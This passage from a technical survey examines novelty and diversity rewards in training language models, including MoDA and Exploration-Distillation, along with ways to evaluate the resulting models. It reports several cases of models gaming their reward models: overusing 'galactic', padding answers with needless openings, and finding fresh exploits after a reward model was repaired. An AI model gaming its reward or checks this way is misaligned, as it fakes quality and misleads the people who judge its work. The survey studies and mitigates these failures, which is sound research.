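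In mathematics, a program can check whether an output is good enough to earn a novelty bonus. In writing, that check needs a quality model, which the model being trained can also learn to exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write stories, with a reward model of readers' preferences as the only reward. The reward kept rising over 200 steps, but the score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A novelty bonus might have favoured a story without that word, but only if the story also passed the quality check.

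Repairing the quality model doesn't necessarily prevent new exploits. In a second task, counselling, Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 examples of the policy's exploits to the reward model's 30,000 original training pairs. A new policy found mostly different exploits, and its benchmark score fell again. The old and new reward models matched held-out human preferences at nearly the same rate (78.5% and 78.6%), so the usual accuracy test didn't reveal the problem.

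Dynalize adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and may write one new penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to score highly. A smaller model checks every answer against the current list, and each match deducts 0.5 points. In its developers' tests, the story model trained with these penalties peaked at 62.1 on the benchmark and finished at 60.5, although its reward-model score was lower. The method can only penalise a habit after it appears, and the checks add computing time.

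### Limits on the bonus and on movement

A cap limits how much an answer can gain from being unusual, as in the capped surprisal bonus described earlier. For embeddings, a builder could cap the distance at about 0.3, the typical gap between different ideas about one prompt. An off-topic answer would then get the same reward as a new idea rather than a larger one, so the reward would still need a test of relevance.

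Another way to limit the bonus is to restrict which answers can receive it. For image generators, *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) multiplies an image's advantage by its distance from its nearest neighbour, but only when the advantage is positive, so a below-average image can't gain by being unusual.

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, but as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, it doesn't repair the flawed reward. It is also much better at blocking noise than at preventing repetition. Suppose the reference model splits its answers evenly among four good solutions. A policy that always gives the same one has a divergence of $\log 4$, or 1.4 nats. With a penalty weight of 0.1, this lowers its reward by 0.14 points. A policy that always writes a string with a reference probability of one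 in a million loses ten times as much.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, observed the same weakness in a mathematics model trained on correctness alone. They continued training from the model's best validation score with different KL weights. Weights from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline, and a weight of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. They instead put one correct answer from the reference model into every training group, so the policy keeps training on solutions it might otherwise drop. According to *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a KL penalty does preserve some diversity if the starting model is reasonably capable.

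The penalty can also be selective. He et al. apply it to only about 10% of images, those that score much higher on the training reward than on two other reward models. In a test of complex image prompts, training with no penalty raised the task score from 0.63 to 0.94 but lowered a separate preference score from 9.7 to 6.9. With an ordinary penalty, the preference score was 10.2, but the task score reached only 0.81. The selective penalty gave a task score of 0.95 and a preference score of 9.3. Someone training a language model could similarly compare several quality models and distrust answers that score highly only on the training reward.

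### MoDA

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) combines a gate, a KL penalty and explicit penalties in a method called MoDA. During training, the model's instructions begin with a line from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", with no description of the roles. Each role writes one answer to the prompt, and the six answers form a GRPO group. A user of the finished model can leave the role out for a single ordinary answer, or cycle through the roles for a varied set.

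The reward for answer $i$ is

$$r_i = \lambda_q\,\mu\tanh\left(\frac{s_i-\tau}{\sigma}\right) + \lambda_d\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \geq \tau]\,\min_{j\neq i}\frac{1-\cos(e_i,e_j)}{2} - \text{penalties}.$$

Here $s_i$ is a reward model's score for the answer, and $e_i$ is the answer's embedding. The second term is the nearest-neighbour distance, which counts only if the answer reaches the threshold $\tau$. To set the threshold, the researchers have the frozen starting model answer each prompt five times and score the results:

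$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar s)$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score. If the five answers score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5 and four of the five would pass. Setting the threshold this way avoids demanding the same score on easy and hard prompts. But in this example, an answer can be worse than the frozen model's average and still earn the full diversity bonus.

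Once an answer has passed, its quality has little effect on the total reward. The tanh function keeps the quality reward between $-\mu$ and $\mu$, and the diversity term is weighted 100 times as heavily. If $\mu$ is 0.5, as the published settings suggest, increasing the nearest-neighbour distance by 0.01 adds as much to the total as raising the quality reward from its minimum to its maximum.

The penalties apply to answers that are longer than 512 tokens, are in the wrong language, or have formatting faults such as mentioning the role. The researchers say quality sometimes fell without the language penalty because the model mixed languages, but they give no figures. For GLM-4-9B, one of the three starting models, they had to make this penalty at least 100 times stronger.

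The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 prompts. In the table, distance is the average embedding distance between answers to open-ended prompts kept out of training. General ability is the average accuracy on seven tests, including mathematics, science questions and instruction-following. With thinking on, the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | Distance | NoveltyBench utility | General ability |
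|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off: before training | 0.132 | 4.58 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, same training data | 0.203 | 5.24 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 4.87 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 5.47 | 73.2% |
| Thinking on: before training | 0.136 | 4.90 | 75.8% |
| DivPO | 0.200 | 5.06 | 71.7% |
| MoDA | 0.909 | 3.39 | 76.8% |

The researchers also removed parts of the method in shorter runs and tested general ability both with and without roles in the instructions.

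| Version | Distance | Ability without roles | Ability with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles in the prompt, no training | 0.145 | 62.9% | 56.6% |
| Quality reward only | 0.131 | 63.2% | 61.8% |
| Diversity reward only | 0.993 | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| No gate, diversity weight 1 | 0.204 | 67.4% | 68.0% |
| No gate, diversity weight 10 | 0.976 | 64.5% | 5.7% |
| No gate, diversity weight 100 | 0.970 | 61.6% | 5.4% |
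| Full reward, one role | 0.239 | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| MoDA | 0.257 | 73.2% | 71.6% |

With a weight of 100 and no gate, the model answered almost nothing correctly when it had a role, which is strong evidence for the gate. A test without roles would have missed this collapse, because accuracy without a role was only 1.3 points below the untrained model's. The numbered roles seem to matter less for variety, since training with one role gave nearly the same distance as training with six.

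The gate didn't stop GLM-4-9B from gaming the quality model. When trained with MoDA, GLM-4-9B learned to open its answers with needless phrases such as "As a model...", and its NoveltyBench utility fell from 4.14 to 2.70. Deleting these openings recovered only about 40% of the loss.

### Exploration-Distillation

Punjwani and Goldblum don't apply the bonus to the released model. Their method, Exploration-Distillation, trains one or more explorer models on mathematics problems with a novelty bonus for correct answers only. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so even a large bonus can't make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. Giving the bonus to all answers made training unstable, because an explorer could raise its reward by writing novel garbage.

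A filter then selects explorer solutions that are correct, finish within the token limit and don't get stuck repeating text. It keeps only the shortest solution to each problem, up to 500 solutions per round. Choosing the shortest should remove much of the padding that a novelty bonus encourages. A separate student model learns to imitate these solutions, then trains on correctness alone with DAPO, the refined version of GRPO. In the full method, the student becomes the starting point for the next round, and the bonus weight falls from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds.

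These are the published averages over five mathematics tests for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.42% | 73.82% |
| Standard (DAPO) | 45.63% | 74.64% |
| DAPO with a direct novelty bonus | 45.08% | 74.43% |
| DAPO with four times the steps | 47.28% | 76.24% |
| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.93% | 77.83% |
| Exploration-Distillation, full method | 51.81% | 83.04% |

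Two of these rows are hard to trust because their figures can be calculated from other results to within 0.01, at all seven published values of $k$ and for all three models in the study. Each figure for the longer DAPO run is the average of those for standard training and one-round Exploration-Distillation. For example, 47.28 is the average of 45.63 and 48.93. Each figure for the direct bonus lies a quarter of the way from standard training back to the untrained model.

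Separate training runs would not produce such exact relations by chance, so the two rows look calculated rather than measured. They could be placeholder values left in the table. Without an explanation, the table is not evidence that the method beats longer training or that a direct bonus lowers accuracy. Punjwani and Goldblum do report that the direct bonus lowered accuracy in a separate experiment with three runs and several bonus weights. They also released their code and checkpoints, so others can repeat the comparison.

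The comparison with standard training doesn't show this problem. With the same 300 updates in total, the full method gained 6.2 points at pass@1 and 8.4 at pass@64. Qwen3-4B gained 3.9 and 6.5 points, and a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model gained 5.1 and 12.4. A classifier of solution methods, which wasn't used in the reward, found about 50% more distinct approaches in the smallest model's answers than in its answers after standard training.

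Both the filter and the final training stage seem necessary. On AIME 2024, accuracy was 52.8% with both, 49.8% without either, and 50.1% for standard training. The choice of novelty formula mattered less. All three formulas beat standard training after one round (see the section on embeddings), but much of the gain came from the 30 problems of AIME 2026. On the other four tests, the average gain was 2.0 points for random network distillation, 1.3 for the elliptical bonus and 0.6 for nearest neighbours.

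The paper also reports two side effects of novelty bonuses. After training with a direct bonus, the model scored slightly lower than before on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction-following, because a reward for mathematics doesn't measure other abilities. The bonus also tended to make the explorers' reasoning less faithful, meaning that the reasoning supported the final answer less often. The student largely avoided both effects.

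Stronger exploration doesn't always help the student. At a bonus weight of 0.75, the explorer averaged 14.4 different final answers per AIME 2024 problem and its student averaged 10.0. At a weight of 2, the explorer averaged 23.6 but its student only 7.9, fewer than the untrained model's 8.9. Applying the method to stories would also bring back the problem of the quality model, because no program can check whether a story is good enough for the student to imitate.

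### Judging the finished model

Builders can first check the finished model with a diversity measure that wasn't used in training. A different embedding model isn't independent enough, since it may make the same mistakes. If the model was trained on embedding distance, its builder could count distinct ideas with a classifier trained on human labels. If it was trained on such a classifier, the builder could have people group the answers. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier evidence that automatic diversity metrics lag behind human judgement.

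People should also compare the models without knowing which is which. They need to see whole sets of answers to judge variety, and single answers to judge quality. The answers should be random samples, not each model's highest-scoring ones. If people prefer the new model 60% of the time, a test needs about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the test needs about 800. The comparison should include a model trained in the same way without the novelty score, and the original model at a higher temperature.

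Quality per distinct answer shows whether the extra variety is worth having. The builder groups the answers by idea, takes the first answer from each group, and reports the average quality of these answers and the share that are worthless.

For problems with checkable answers, pass@k serves a similar purpose. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the standard estimate for one problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

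With 2 correct answers in 64 samples, pass@8 is 24%. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) recommends sampling at least as many answers as the largest $k$ in the claim, and spending any remaining budget on more problems rather than more samples per problem. It also advises reporting how often the token limit cuts answers off, which matters because novelty training can make answers longer. The models being compared should have had equal computing time, including time spent on embeddings, explorers and quality models.

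A large $k$ also rewards guessing, as *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns. Five random guesses at a yes-or-no question will include the right answer 97% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, which measures the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. A problem that the model solves in 3% of its attempts can raise pass@32 but doesn't count toward Cover@0.2.

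Evaluators should also test the model's general ability, using the same instructions and settings that produced the varied answers. Safety tests are necessary even when the training data looks harmless, and the CrPO models' unsafe outputs are another reason to run them. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that training on ordinary instructions made models comply with more harmful requests, and that the same model could give both safe and unsafe answers to the same request. Evaluators should therefore sample several answers to each harmful request. If 2% of answers are unsafe, a set of ten will contain at least one unsafe answer about 18% of the time.

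The starting model must also be safe enough that a test can detect a decline in safety. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested safety alongside diversity, but some of its models had such weak safeguards before training that their safety could not fall much further.

Finally, someone has to read the answers. A useful selection includes random answers, the answers with the highest novelty scores, and several complete sets of answers, each for a single prompt. Reading across prompts also matters, because a word such as "galactic" can seem natural in any one story even when the model overuses it.

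### An audit of MoDA

MoDA is a good test of this procedure because its paper reports so much. It uses three diversity measures, all based on sentence embeddings, like the reward. The most independent is a classifier that predicts whether two answers differ, but it takes embeddings as input and was trained on another model's labels rather than people's. With thinking off, the classifier's score rose only from 0.400 to 0.472, while the average embedding distance more than tripled. The evaluation uses NoveltyBench's prompts and utility score but not its count of distinct answers, which would have been a better check.

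Many of the answers given with thinking on are probably off-topic or poor. Their distance of 0.909 is greater than the 0.8 to 0.9 that Schaeffer and colleagues report for answers to unrelated prompts, although those figures come from a different embedding model. It is also close to the 0.993 of the model trained on diversity alone, which got almost everything wrong when it had a role. NoveltyBench utility fell by 31%, although more variety should have raised it if the new answers were any good.

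The paper nevertheless presents this model as better than its rivals in both diversity and quality. For the open-ended prompts, it measures quality by average accuracy on the seven general-ability tests, which the model took without roles. An ablation in the paper shows that a model can do nearly as well as before on those tests while almost all its answers with roles are wrong, so the 76.8% accuracy is not evidence that the varied answers were good.

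The results are better with thinking off, where NoveltyBench utility rose from 4.58 to 5.47 and the shorter run kept its accuracy with roles. Quality scores fell slightly on both scientific tasks. One of these scores measures an idea's similarity to a real later paper, which could penalise a good but different idea. The main results pair an accuracy of 73.2% with a distance of 0.482, but the ablation pairs the same accuracy with a distance of 0.257, so the headline accuracy and distance may come from different checkpoints.

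Two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, account for 83% of the gain in general ability with thinking off. The average gain on the other five tests was 2.4 points. With thinking on, the total gain was 1 point, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 90.3% to 83.9%. The pass@5 results, which count a question as correct if any of five answers is right, are not very informative for the yes-or-no test BoolQ. MoDA scored 93.9% on it with thinking off, while coin flips would score 97%.

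The evaluation includes no human comparison and no safety test, although the researchers themselves warn that more varied answers could be misleading or unsafe.

The published samples show more variety but also new faults. Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, MoDA named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original model. Asked for a random chess reply to the opening move 1. b3, one role gave a second move for White instead of one for Black. Two other roles gave identically worded replies, including the same result for an imaginary die roll.

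When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four had similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.
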